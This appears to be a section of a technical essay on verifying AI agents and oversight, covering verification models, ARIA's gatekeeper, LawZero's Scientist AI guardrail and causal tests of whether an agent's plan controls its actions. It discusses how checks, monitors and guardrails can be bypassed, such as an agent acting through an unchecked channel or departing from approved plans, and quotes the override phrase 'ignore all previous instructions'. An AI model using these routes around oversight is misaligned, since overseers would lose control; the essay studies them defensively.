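Suppose the robot's policy network has learned to save power by cutting through the kitchen whenever its battery is low, and nobody has noticed. A proof about the whole policy must hold for every history that the verification model allows, including those with a low battery. If the shortcut is too dangerous, no sound proof exists and the robot fails verification. The overseer doesn't need to find out that the network plans, or what it is planning for.

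The proof does depend on the verification model, so it doesn't cover the detour if that model assumes a full battery. It also applies only to the network the verifier examined, so it wouldn't cover that network after further training. Such proofs take a lot of specialist work even for fairly simple software. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to hand this work to AI systems that know only mathematics and computer science.

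A verifier can instead check each output before releasing it, as when it blocked the robot from the north corridor at noon. Hidden planning can influence what the robot proposes, but it can't change the verifier's rule for accepting proposals.

However, checking only the next movement can catch a danger too late. The robot might drive into a narrow passage that it can leave only through a crowd. The verifier would reject the exit, and the robot would be stuck there, blocking a fire escape. To reject the entrance instead, the verifier has to consider what could follow each step. The limit also has to cover the right period. A robot that makes 100 trips a day, each with an independent 1% risk of collision, has a 63% chance of at least one collision on any given day.

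The check also has to cover every route by which the agent can affect the world. If it covers only the wheels, and the robot also has a loudspeaker, the robot could clear the north corridor by announcing a fire. Someone could get hurt in the rush even if every wheel command passes the check. Some routes are physical, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the underlying hardware, which the proofs left out.

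Both kinds of guarantee can therefore survive hidden planning, but neither survives a verification model that omits the relevant danger.

### Guarantees that depend on labelled parts

A proof about a large system may be more manageable in pieces. In *compositional* verification, each component has a contract stating what it guarantees if its inputs meet certain conditions, and the verifier combines the contracts into a proof about the whole. The robot might have three:

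- **Perception:** lists every person within five metres.
- **Planner:** never chooses a path within a metre of a listed person.
- **Motor controller:** stays within ten centimetres of the chosen path.

Together these contracts imply that the robot stays at least 90 centimetres from everyone nearby, if people stand still. If training has led the perception module to list only the people in the robot's way, which is a case of absorption, its contract is false and so is the conclusion. If a reactive policy also drives the wheels, the robot can hit someone even when all three contracts describe their own modules correctly, because the controller no longer determines the movement alone.

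Hidden planning inside a module does no harm if the verifier has proved that the module meets its contract and confirmed that nothing else reaches the motors. Problems arise when engineers assume that the module meets a contract because of its name or because it did so in ordinary tests. Some contracts are also hard to state. For example, "lists every person" requires a definition of how people appear to a camera. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend specifying safety for the whole system where the parts are hard to define. They also describe methods for automatically inferring how to divide the system into components and what contracts those components should have.

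Redundancy can fail for a similar reason. If a camera module and a laser module each miss one person in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both miss only one person in a million. If they have learned the same shortcut, both could miss as many as one person in 1,000.

A specification can also refer to what the agent believes. "Harmful advice" is hard to define formally because whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the world. A developer could instead require that a chatbot never give advice it *believes* to be harmful. Dalrymple and colleagues note that verifying this would require a reliable way to extract the system's beliefs, which is difficult when the system is a black box.

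A verifier might read the collision risk for the north corridor from the robot's world model and find that it is 0.5%, within the limit. But the policy network may have learned its own estimate separately, and the robot may act on that one. The proof would then be about a number that has little to do with the robot's choices. Even perfect access to the robot's beliefs would not guarantee safety, because a robot that doesn't know about a glass door can break it without violating the specification.

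The verifier's own labels can be unreliable. Some specifications use a neural network to recognize concepts such as "person". If that network fails to recognize people in wheelchairs, the verifier can certify a robot that runs into them, regardless of the robot's internals.

### How errors in the verification model add up

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect of an imperfect verification model. Suppose a proof shows that the robot is safe for n steps according to the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The probability that the robot is safe in reality is then at least

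(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, a seven-step trip down the south corridor is safe with probability at least 0.993. Over 1,000 steps, or about 143 such trips, the bound drops to 0.37. To guarantee 99% safety over 1,000 steps, ε would have to be about one in 100,000.

This is only a lower limit, because most errors in a model don't hurt anyone. But the formula also assumes that the chance of an error is still at most ε after any run of error-free steps. If we know only that each step's overall error probability is at most ε, the errors could be spread so that no two ever occur together, and the guarantee weakens to 1 − nε, which is zero when ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000.

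Hidden planning matters here, although the proof does not account for it. The verifier rejects high-reward actions that its model correctly rates as too dangerous, so an agent that searches for high rewards may favour equally rewarding actions whose dangers the model underestimates. An ε measured on ordinary trips could therefore be too low for the trips the agent chooses.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring the system for signs that the world model is wrong, and approving the system for a limited period at a time. Shorter periods make each proof easier, but they reduce the total risk only if people correct the world model between periods.

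#### A test of learned guardrails

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a much weaker kind of output check. A language model predicted the consequences of each action an agent proposed, and a gate sent the action back for revision if those consequences were too risky. By default, the same model served as both agent and predictor. This predictor is a level 1 verification model with no guarantee, but the test gives some idea of how learned predictions perform as a safety check.

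The table compares agents without predictions to agents with the gate. The first two columns are scores out of 100 on digital office-style workflows, and the last is the share of simulated household tasks that the agent completed with confirmed safety.

| Agent | Safety score | Task completion | Safe household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
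| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The gate improved safety for every agent on the digital workflows, but for only one agent on the household tasks. The gate used about six times as much text processing on the workflows. When agents received the predictions as advice, without a gate, two of the four became less safe on the workflows.

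Poor predictions are part of the explanation. Most actions are harmless, so a predictor can be accurate overall and still miss many of the risky ones. The safety predictions also got much worse further ahead. But Zhao and colleagues found that some of the safety gains persisted when they corrupted the predictions, so an agent may act more carefully after any interruption. A better safety record is therefore weak evidence that the verification model is accurate, or even that its content affects the outcome. Even with predictions that the researchers had verified in a sandbox, agents still broke safety rules later in the task.

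### ARIA's gatekeeper

The best-funded attempt to build guaranteed safe AI came from ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, set out the original plan for a "gatekeeper" that would let an autonomous AI agent act only within agreed limits. It had three parts:

1. AI tools help experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, along with a safety specification. Teams of people audit the model.
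2. Another AI searches for a proof that the autonomous system meets the specification. It produces a certificate that a small, formally verified program can check.
3. A training process turns a powerful AI model into a neural network that is easier to verify.

One specification might limit the probability that the AI injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. The plan also allowed for a fast verifier that checks decisions during operation. If verification failed, a backup policy would take over. It would perform worse but have stronger safety guarantees across more situations.

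The gatekeeper thus combined proofs about whole policies with checks on outputs, and didn't depend on the agent's internal plan. It also didn't depend on the AI that found the proofs being trustworthy, because the checker would reject an invalid proof. However, a proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from the verification model, which an AI helped write, but not that the model matches the building, so the proposal relied on human auditors to check that.

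The programme aimed to show that a system with these guarantees could outperform existing methods in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid. A revised plan also accepted estimates that are certain to be correct only with unlimited computation, if they included a search for worst cases. These estimates are at verifier level 7, just below the framework's threshold for a strong guarantee.

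#### The change of direction

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the main machine-learning phase shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier AI had improved faster than expected, so many of the capabilities a specialized team would have developed now seemed likely to arrive anyway. Dalrymple had also thought that probably no applicant would win the funding. ARIA decided to put more effort into general tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and its leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

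It later also dropped the next round of projects on physical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page states that progress in AI had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk, dual-use AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper offers little protection if anyone can run the AI without it.

Ammann, who had taken over as director, confirmed the new direction in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026. Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, and that the programme would focus on making society more resilient. The programme moved £18 million from machine learning to tools. ARIA has since put £22 million of the programme's £59 million into eight cybersecurity projects, including work on containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices.

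ARIA cancelled the work that was meant to show that a learned controller could have verified safety bounds and still outperform the alternatives, so the programme has not tested that claim. The cancellation doesn't show that a gatekeeper can't work, since ARIA's reasons were the pace of AI and the politics around it.

Cybersecurity is an easier place to start because much of the world to be modelled is software with exact rules. Ammann cites an earlier US programme in which verified software components, including some on a manned helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend mostly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. People who didn't produce a proof also need good reason to believe that it applies to the system in front of them. For the robot, that means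 confirming that the network on its computer is the one the verifier examined.

### Scientist AI

The deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, one of the framework's co-authors, wants to learn the verification model from data. *AI and World Models* (2026) describes his 2025 design for a "Scientist AI" as a probabilistic world model with an inference machine that answers questions about it. The system could serve as a guardrail by predicting the effects of actions that another AI recommends, but it would not act on the world itself. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes the aim as high intelligence with limited goal-directedness and limited means of acting.

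LawZero, the nonprofit developing the idea, announced a formal safety case in July 2026. The announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), presents the safety case as a response to AI systems that quietly become goal-directed because they learn to imitate people and optimize for outcomes.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes the central component, the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. Given "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", it might return 0.05. Its training data separates facts from claims. If a receptionist says the north corridor is empty, the data records that the receptionist said so, and when and where. Whether the corridor was empty is an unknown that the Predictor estimates. Training rewards the Predictor only for how well it accounts for a fixed set of data, not for what happens after people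 use its answers.

Before releasing an answer, the system estimates how much more likely the answer would make a specified harm, compared with releasing nothing. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, but also a 30% chance that answering would lead to harm, so the system withholds the answer. A guardrail for the robot could similarly compare the risk of driving north with the risk of waiting.

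This checks the robot's outputs, so the robot's hidden planning doesn't undermine it directly. But the verification model is now a neural network too, and could have the same problems as the robot's network.

#### Where the Predictor has to mean what it says

The Predictor seldom gets confirmation of whether a contested claim is true, so it could come to treat "someone was hurt in the north corridor" as meaning "someone reported being hurt in the north corridor". Its probabilities would look sensible on most questions, but the guardrail would approve an action that led to an accident nobody was likely to report.

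In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) expect training to discourage the Predictor from giving a statement about an injury a twisted meaning. A real injury explains many records at once, such as a hospital visit, a dented robot and several witness accounts, so a Predictor that uses the statement in its ordinary sense can account for the data more compactly. They treat this as an assumption to test, for instance by checking whether the Predictor answers paraphrases consistently and distinguishes "X is true" from "someone said X". The argument is plausible where there is plenty of evidence, but unreported accidents leave few records, and, as with value-equivalent models, training can't correct a difference that never affects the loss.

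The design also includes an Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements that might be relevant to a question. The Predictor assigns them probabilities, and the system averages over several sets of statements to get its answer. For the robot, one statement might be "the meeting ends at noon". These statements are used to calculate the answer, so they are more likely to have influenced it than an explanation written afterwards. However, the Predictor can also answer without the Explainer. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the Predictor might hold beliefs it can't express in words, and that a hidden optimizer could produce coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety.

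#### The safety bound

Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

The definition of R groups all possible Predictors by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, before training favours some Predictors over others. C is the most that training can multiply that share. To use hypothetical figures, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

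Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require the guardrail to underestimate risk many times in a coordinated way. They expect C to be modest because training never rewards a Predictor for the consequences of its answers. The theorem doesn't require anyone to read the Predictor's hidden beliefs, which is an important advantage.

The counting argument assumes that many errors need many causes. If a disaster requires the guardrail to underestimate risk on 50 separate occasions, with an independent one-in-ten chance each time, the probability of all 50 errors is 10⁻⁵⁰. But if the Predictor misunderstands "hurt" in the way described above, that one mistake could cause all 50. The theorem would still hold, but R or C could be far larger than the counting argument implies. The case for a small bound therefore depends partly on the Predictor's statements having their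 ordinary meanings.

The safety case also doesn't cover errors caused by limited data or computation, deliberate misuse, or the safety of an agent built around the Predictor. It measures harm by the best conclusions available from the data, and those conclusions may miss a hazard. Bengio and colleagues specify what the process of separating facts from claims must achieve, but they don't yet provide a complete algorithm for it.

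### Learned world models that a verifier can check

ARIA and LawZero both put the world model outside the agent. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) instead proposes verifying the agent's own world model while the agent learns. Delgrange considers it brittle to train a policy first and verify it afterwards, because an agent in a changing environment has to keep adapting.

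In this design, the world model turns observations into latent states, and the policy learns to act on those states directly. A verifier analyses the world model to determine whether the policy meets the specification within the model and how closely the model matches the environment. The second result is essential because the model belongs to the agent. If the model assigns the same latent state to an empty corridor and a corridor with a person in it, a proof of safety within the model may be worthless.

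The policy sees the environment only through the latent states, which removes the most obvious way to bypass the world model. The design doesn't ensure that each state means what an auditor thinks it means, and the policy network could still plan in its own way. That planning affects the proof only through the actions it leads to, provided that the verifier analyses the actual policy and the measured gap between model and environment is reliable.

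Delgrange acknowledges that this gap is hard to measure. In one example, a delivery robot trains mainly in a warehouse's main corridor and then finds a shortcut that it has rarely used. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but was trained without any data on the forklifts that drive there. The verifier has to mark the route as uncertified. Current methods for estimating the model's error often assume that the data stays the same or that the agent has explored everywhere. Delgrange proposes updating the estimates as the agent gathers data, and accepting a new policy only if it is an improvement under every model consistent with that data.

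When the environment changes, a language model could also write a new world model as a short program. A standard verification tool would check the program against the specification and return any counterexamples for the language model to fix. People could read the program more easily than a latent state, though the tool can't check whether the program describes the warehouse correctly. The proposal is a research agenda and reports no experiments of its own.

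### Objections to feasibility

Dalrymple and colleagues offer three replies to the common objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. First, a model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. Second, an AI that can carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so good enough models must be possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit.

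The first reply is sound, but the (1 − ε)ⁿ bound shows how quickly an accurately stated guarantee can become too weak to use. The second is less convincing, because a dangerous agent may need to understand only one weakness, while the verification model has to cover all of them. The agent's knowledge may also be in a form that people can't audit, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that models of human behaviour may have to trade accuracy for readability. The third reply is a fair defence against rival methods, but it doesn't show that any method will be good enough.

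*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues from its theorems that a Scientist AI guardrail can't reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful AI. It adds that if the guardrail has to be as intelligent as the agent it oversees, as Bengio's 2025 proposal acknowledged, there is little reason to use the untrusted agent.

LawZero expects familiar tricks to work less well on the Predictor, because the Predictor would treat "ignore all previous instructions" as a fact about what someone wrote, not as a command. LawZero also says this needs more study, and the safety case excludes adversarial queries. The objection is weaker against a gatekeeper that rejects everything it can't prove safe, because that gatekeeper doesn't have to recognize every harmful action. However, it will also reject some harmless ones.

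On the second point, Bengio and colleagues partly agree with the critics. They would supply any necessary agency through explicit, auditable code around the Predictor. This code could consult an untrusted agent but wouldn't have to. Such an agent could still be useful if checking an action is easier than thinking of it. This is clearly true of formal proofs, which can take years to find and moments to check. It is much less clear for a robot's route through a crowded building, where the checker has to predict the same people's movements as the robot does.

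## Testing and enforcing the link between the inspected module and behaviour

Checking a robot's commands against a verification model works only where someone can build a good enough model. Elsewhere, the overseer may have to rely on the robot's own plan. The overseer then has to test whether that plan controls the robot's movements, by changing the plan and observing what the robot does.

### Changing the plan, then changing the view

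Let x be what the robot's cameras show, and m(x) the plan its planner writes in response. In normal use the two change together, but in a test the overseer can save the plan from one situation and load it in another. Let S(x, m) be the probability that the robot turns south when it sees x and has plan m. If x is an empty north corridor and x′ a crowded one, three differences matter:

- **Total effect:** S(x′, m(x′)) − S(x, m(x)). This is how much the crowd changes the robot's behaviour in ordinary use.
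- **Indirect effect:** S(x, m(x′)) − S(x, m(x)). The view stays the same and only the plan changes.
- **Direct effect:** S(x′, m(x)) − S(x, m(x)). The plan stays the same and only the view changes.

Mediation is strong if the indirect effect is close to the total effect and the direct effect is close to zero. The table gives hypothetical figures for four robots. The middle columns give the probability that the robot turns south for each pairing of view and plan, and the last two columns are in percentage points.

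| What makes the robot turn south | Empty, plan "north" | Empty, plan "south" | Crowded, plan "north" | Crowded, plan "south" | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | 2% | 98% | 2% | 98% | 96 | 0 |
| The camera | 2% | 2% | 98% | 98% | 0 | 96 |
| Either one | 2% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 96 | 96 |
| Only both together | 2% | 2% | 2% | 98% | 0 | 0 |

With its own plan in place, each of these robots turns south 2% of the time when the corridor is empty and 98% when it is crowded, so nobody could tell them apart on ordinary trips.

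The "either one" robot shows why changing the plan isn't enough. It turns south when given a "south" plan, so it seems to follow the plan. But suppose the north corridor is crowded and someone spills oil in the south one. The overseer changes the plan to "north", intending the robot to move slowly through the crowd. The robot detects the crowd and drives south into the oil despite the plan.

The "both together" robot scores zero on both tests, although its plan and its camera both affect its behaviour. Their effect shows up when the tests start from the crowded corridor, where changing either one cuts the chance of turning south from 98% to 2%. The tests therefore have to start from each situation in turn.

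It also matters which record the overseer changes. MuZero chooses its moves by visit count, so overwriting the counts always changes the move and doesn't show whether the predicted states had any influence. A more useful test is to change what the world model predicts, for example by adding a reward of −50 to the north corridor, and run the search again.

### Swapping, deleting and corrupting

Li and colleagues changed their customer-service agents' choices far more by swapping plans than by deleting the "A first" plan. A simple identity relates the two effects. Write p(A | plan) for the probability that the agent looks up item A first:

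p(A | A plan) − p(A | B plan) = [p(A | A plan) − p(A | no plan)] + [p(A | no plan) − p(A | B plan)]

For GPT-5.6 Luna on the retail tasks, this came to 90.6 = 6.0 + 84.6 percentage points. Luna already tended to start with A, so the A plan could add at most 15.1 points. Deleting the B plan changed how often Luna chose B by 91.4 points. A researcher who ran only one deletion could have reported that the agent nearly ignored its plan or that it nearly always followed it, depending on which plan they deleted.

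The same agent can also behave differently on identical inputs. When Li and colleagues ran each retail plan twice, Luna's outcome changed in about 5% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini's in about 13%. Without repeated runs, an overseer could mistake this randomness for an effect of the plan.

Replacing an agent's plan gives stronger evidence that the plan governs behaviour if the agent follows the new plan than if its behaviour merely changes. In the maze experiment by Okcu and colleagues, transplanting reasoning into the model raised the average probability of the action that reasoning supported to between 0.60 and 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the action the model would otherwise have taken. As a check, they inserted a neutral sentence, which changed the preferred action in 9.6% of cases. Text had less influence once the model strongly preferred an action, so a swap made late in the reasoning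 may understate the influence of earlier text.

#### One kind of text, two kinds of output

The same kind of model can follow its reasoning for one output and nearly ignore it for another. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied driving models that write their reasoning before they act. They replaced the reasoning with a fixed text that didn't fit the scene and left the images unchanged. On a task where the model names the direction to drive, its F1 score fell from 72.1% to 11.8%. When they kept the model's own reasoning and randomly inverted only the direction words, the score was 16.8%, so the model was following the stated conclusion and not just reacting to strange text.

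On a second task, where the model plots a path to a target, the mismatched text raised the average error only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres. This result is much closer to what Song and colleagues found when they swapped decisions in a driving agent that also produced trajectories. An overseer who tested the spoken direction and assumed the path would follow it could be badly wrong.

Lin and colleagues also measured the contribution of the reasoning as

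log p(d | v, p, r) − log p(d | v, p, r̃)

where d is the correct decision, v the image, p the instructions, r the reasoning and r̃ meaningless padding of the same length. The result was 1.81 for directions and 0.09 for paths. With natural logarithms, the reasoning made the correct direction about six times as likely and the correct path about 1.1 times as likely. They have a similar measure for the image, but its formula leaves out the reasoning, so it may combine the direct effect with the part that passes through the text.

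#### Predicted video

For robots that predict video before acting, *What Matters in Designing World Action Models* compared two ways of damaging the prediction. Mixing noise into the predicted frames changed the robots' actions by less than 1%, even at the strongest setting. Reversing the order of the frames changed the actions by 2.3% to 2.4% in familiar conditions and lowered success by 6% to 11%. In unfamiliar conditions, it changed the actions by 12.8% to 14.4% and lowered success by 24% to 32%.

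So the predictions do influence these robots, but mainly through the order of events. A frame's content seems to affect the robot's behaviour less than its place in the sequence, which is a problem for an overseer who checks the frames for a person in the way. However, noise made up at most half of the mixture, so the policy might still have been able to recognize a person. Replacing a predicted empty corridor with a predicted crowded one would test the effect of content more directly.

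### Tests on a network's internal states

An auditor can easily edit a written plan. If the plan consists of numbers inside a network, the auditor has to find it before changing it, and some of the available methods support stronger claims than others.

**Decoding** shows that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it, as *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out in reviewing these methods. For example, a probe might read "crowd ahead" from the robot's latent state even if that information doesn't affect what the robot does. Attention weights, which measure how strongly one part of a text draws on another, have the same weakness. One of Song and colleagues' driving agents gave about a fifth of its attention to its reasoning while writing the trajectory, but swapping the decision barely affected the scores of a closely related agent.

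**Ablation** removes a component or erases a signal to test whether the behaviour depends on it. If the robot can no longer avoid crowds after an auditor erases the "crowd" signal, that signal was probably necessary. But the auditor may also have damaged something else, so erasing an unrelated signal of similar size is a useful comparison.

**Activation patching**, which Jenner and colleagues used on Leela's chess network, tests whether particular internal numbers carry a difference in behaviour between two runs. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) scores this as

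1 − J_patched / J_original

where J_original is the difference between the outputs of the two runs, and J_patched is what remains of it after copying. If the robot's action probabilities differ by 0.60 between an empty corridor and a crowded one, and by 0.15 after the auditor copies one layer across, that layer scores 0.75. The study tried every layer of several language models at a range of positions and kept the best score for each prompt. For most models, these averaged a perfect 1.000. It draws only the modest conclusion that a strong causal route exists, since the best result of a large search says little about how much the other layers contribute.

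**Interchange interventions**, part of an approach called *causal abstraction*, test a whole explanation of how the robot works. The auditor first draws a simple diagram of how the robot is supposed to work, such as "crowd → plan → turn". The auditor then runs the robot in two situations, copies the values in the part of the network that supposedly holds the plan from one run into the other, and checks whether the robot does what the diagram predicts. For example, copying the "north" plan from a run in an empty corridor into a run with a crowd should send the robot north. The score is the share of pairs for which the prediction is right.

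The auditor should leave out pairs where both runs lead to the same turn, because the prediction would come true even if the copied numbers did nothing. The auditor should also choose which numbers represent the plan before running the final test, because a flexible enough search could otherwise find some set that fits the diagram by chance. The Sokoban interventions in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* met a similarly demanding standard, because they had to produce one particular route.

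### How a careful test can still mislead

A *backup pathway* can hide a module's influence. Suppose the robot normally follows its plan but switches to its reactive policy when the plan is missing. Deleting the plan would have no visible effect, and the overseer would wrongly conclude that the plan had never mattered. Swapping in a different plan avoids triggering the backup. But a swap can also mislead, as with the "either one" robot, where it reveals the plan's influence but hides a second route that can overrule the plan.

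Interventions can also create situations that the network has never encountered. A robot with a "south, crowd ahead" plan and an empty corridor in view may hesitate because the combination is unfamiliar. Mehta and Datta had a similar problem when they compared an agent's internal states with and without its plan. The two versions matched almost perfectly before the plan appeared, as they should. But when Mehta and Datta also removed the agent's reasoning from only one version, a difference of 0.0199 showed up before the plan appeared. They recommend making the same edits to both versions and adding controls such as filler text of equal length and plans with shuffled contents.

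One way to avoid strange combinations is to test in situations where both plans are sensible, such as a fork where both corridors are clear. Li and colleagues did this by choosing tasks in which either lookup could come first. However, the overseer most needs the robot to follow its plan when another part of the robot strongly favours a different action.

A test of one decision can also miss later effects. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* notes that a changed action alters the history on which later decisions depend, so researchers have to let the interaction continue after the change. If an edited plan sends the robot north, the overseer should let it finish the trip, because it might turn round at the first doorway.

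These results hold only for the kinds of situations tested. The frame-reversal experiment would have greatly understated the influence of predicted video if the researchers had used only familiar conditions, and the same restriction could overstate it in another system. If an overseer swaps the plan in 300 randomly chosen situations and the robot follows the new plan every time, the failure rate in situations of the same kind could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence). Those 300 successes put no bound on the failure rate in a different kind of situation, such as a corridor full of smoke.

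### How much the inspector can't cover

Suppose the tests show that the robot usually follows its plan. Let F be the event that it follows an approved plan from start to finish, and H the event that someone gets hurt. In every harmful trip the robot either followed the plan or departed from it, so

P(H) = P(H and F) + P(H and not F) ≤ P(H and F) + P(not F)

Better inspection of plans reduces only the first term, the chance that the robot follows an approved plan that causes harm. The second term is the chance that the robot does something other than follow an approved plan.

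Suppose the robot has a 97% chance of keeping to each step, given that it has kept to all the earlier ones. Its chance of following a whole five-step plan is then 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86, so the bound can't fall below about 14%, even if the inspector never approves a harmful plan. Over 50 steps, the chance of following the whole plan falls to about 22%. To bring the chance of departing from a five-step plan below 1%, the robot would need to keep to each step about 99.8% of the time.

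The result depends on the condition "given that it has kept to all the earlier ones". If 97% is only the overall rate at each step, anywhere from 3% to 15% of five-step trips could include a departure, depending on whether departures are concentrated in a few trips or spread across many.

By this measure, plans were a poor guide to behaviour in Oota and colleagues' study of language-model agents, where at least 55% of runs on three kinds of task departed from the agent's own plan.

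The actual risk of harm is lower than the bound because most departures are harmless. If one departure in 50 hurt someone, the 14% would contribute a risk of about 0.3%. But the overseer can't learn what fraction of departures are harmful by reading plans, and departures may be most common where they are most dangerous. For example, a person stepping out of a doorway could both make the robot abandon its plan and create the risk of a collision.

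A monitor that stops the robot when it leaves the approved route can reduce the second term without explaining why the robot left. If it caught 90% of departures in time, the uncovered share would fall from 14% to 1.4%, plus any risk from stopping suddenly. Earlier warning may also be possible. Mehta and Datta examined 31 runs that a language model had judged to match their plans poorly. In 74% of them, the plan's measured effect on the agent's internal states had faded before the first judged departure. This isn't yet a practical alarm, because they analysed finished runs and the measurement requires a second run without the plan.

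Vague plans make adherence look better than it is. A robot whose plan is "deliver the parcel" will follow it on nearly every trip, including one where it knocks someone over. The harm then counts under the first term instead of the second, but the inspector still cannot foresee it.

### Designing the link in

Developers can also build an agent so that the inspected part has to govern the agent's behaviour. Each method addresses some of the conditions that inspection depends on, but not others.

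#### Executing the approved plan

The most direct remedy for weak mediation is to let ordinary software carry out the plan. If the overseer approves seven wheel commands for the south corridor, a simple program sends them without further input from any network. The robot can then depart from the plan only through a mechanical or software fault.

The planner in *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) links predictions to choices in a similar way. It simulates taking each candidate action once and doing nothing afterwards. It discards any candidate whose predicted states break a safety rule at any point, picks the best of the rest, and defers if none remain. An overseer with the record could repeat the calculation and get the same choice. But the simulation covers only what happens if the robot stands still after the action, and an action that is safe in that case may be unsafe if the robot keeps driving.

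Even a module that governs behaviour can make wrong predictions. *Outcome-Aware Agents* includes a check for one source of error. The planner takes the model's prediction for no action, then overwrites the variables that the action sets. For the delivery robot, this could mean moving its position one step north and letting the model predict the rest. If the forecasts improve, the model had been handling actions badly; if not, the fault is probably in what it has learned about the building. The method is exact only where all of an action's other effects come through the variables it sets.

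A robot following fixed commands can't respond to surprises, such as a child running into the corridor. Approving one step at a time lets the robot adapt, but requires far more approvals and can lead it into a passage with no safe way out. A plan with conditions, such as "stop if anyone comes within two metres", is a reasonable compromise if the planner can foresee the conditions.

Longer tasks also need steps that no motor can execute directly. "Go to the bend" doesn't specify a speed or a distance from the wall, so another component, the *executor*, has to interpret it. The tutorial *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) describes robots in which a video model generates an imagined future and a second network works out the movements that would produce it. It warns that errors in the imagined subgoals may carry over into the movements. This hurts performance, but errors should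 carry over if the imagined future controls the robot. However, the overseer has approved only the picture, and many different movements, some gentle and some not, could lead to it.

#### Limiting what the executor can see

If the executor receives the approved step and readings from the wheels, but no images of the corridor, it can't have a rule of its own about crowds. The direct effect of the camera on the movement is then zero by construction. The robot still needs a way to detect the child, so a practical design would add an emergency brake with its own camera. The brake is another route around the plan, but a much narrower one if it can only stop the robot.

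The plan itself could still carry hidden information. If the planner and executor train together, they might come to use "7 steps" for a fast trip and "seven steps" for a slow one. A concept's exact value can leak the answer in a bottleneck model in a similar way. A fixed vocabulary, or a program that rewords each plan before passing it on, would remove such signals but could also remove details the executor needs.

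Requiring a model to write out its reasoning before it decides can reduce performance. Lin and colleagues' strongest driving model scored 73.5% on directions without written reasoning, 72.1% when it wrote its reasoning first, and 74.5% when trained to decide first and explain afterwards. On a robot arm, the success rate was 62.0% without reasoning, 67.1% with reasoning first and 69.2% with the explanation afterwards. Developers who want better performance may therefore have a reason to put the explanation last, where it can't influence the action it explains. The loss isn't inevitable, since more concise and better-organized reasoning raised the driving model's reasoning-first score to 73.9%.

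Writing the reasoning before the decision doesn't guarantee that it influences the decision either. Lin and colleagues trained another version of the model half on reasoning first and half on deciding first. Even when this version wrote its reasoning before choosing a direction, the reasoning's contribution was 0.31, compared with 1.81 for the model trained only to reason first. Someone reading the two models' outputs would not see this difference.

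#### Keeping the labels true

Other remedies repair legibility by making a module's output mean what its label suggests. In the question-answering networks described earlier, training modules on their own labelled examples made them more faithful, and so did replacing a powerful counting module with one that could only add. For the delivery robot, someone would have to label the people in thousands of images, including those standing harmlessly against the wall. Developers could also restrict the planner to adding up listed costs, so that it couldn't do the perception module's work. This planner would do poorly when costs don't add, as when one person in a corridor leaves room for the robot but two people block it.

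Neither method makes the robot act on the improved output. A perception module might list everyone correctly while a separate signal controls the wheels, so developers would need to combine truthful labels with a restricted executor.

A world model written as code is more legible. A building manager can read, question and test a line such as "if more than three people are in the corridor, collision risk = 10%" before the robot moves. After an update, the manager can see which lines have changed. It is also easy to test the model's influence on the robot's behaviour by changing 10% to 90% and checking whether the robot starts avoiding busy corridors.

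The drawback is that a person or a language model has to write down every rule that matters, which is practical for lift timetables but much harder for how people react to a robot behind them. A neural network also still has to count the people in the corridor from camera images. If it counts only those in the robot's way, the predicted risk can be wrong even when the code is faultless.

These measures do little for completeness. A two-step plan can lead towards the busy kitchen even if its labels are accurate and the robot executes it exactly. Developers could require every plan to continue until the parcel arrives, so that the robot doesn't need a value estimate for the rest of the trip. The world model would then have to predict further ahead, where its errors are usually larger. An output check against a verification model is still a useful backstop.

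### Measurements that are still missing

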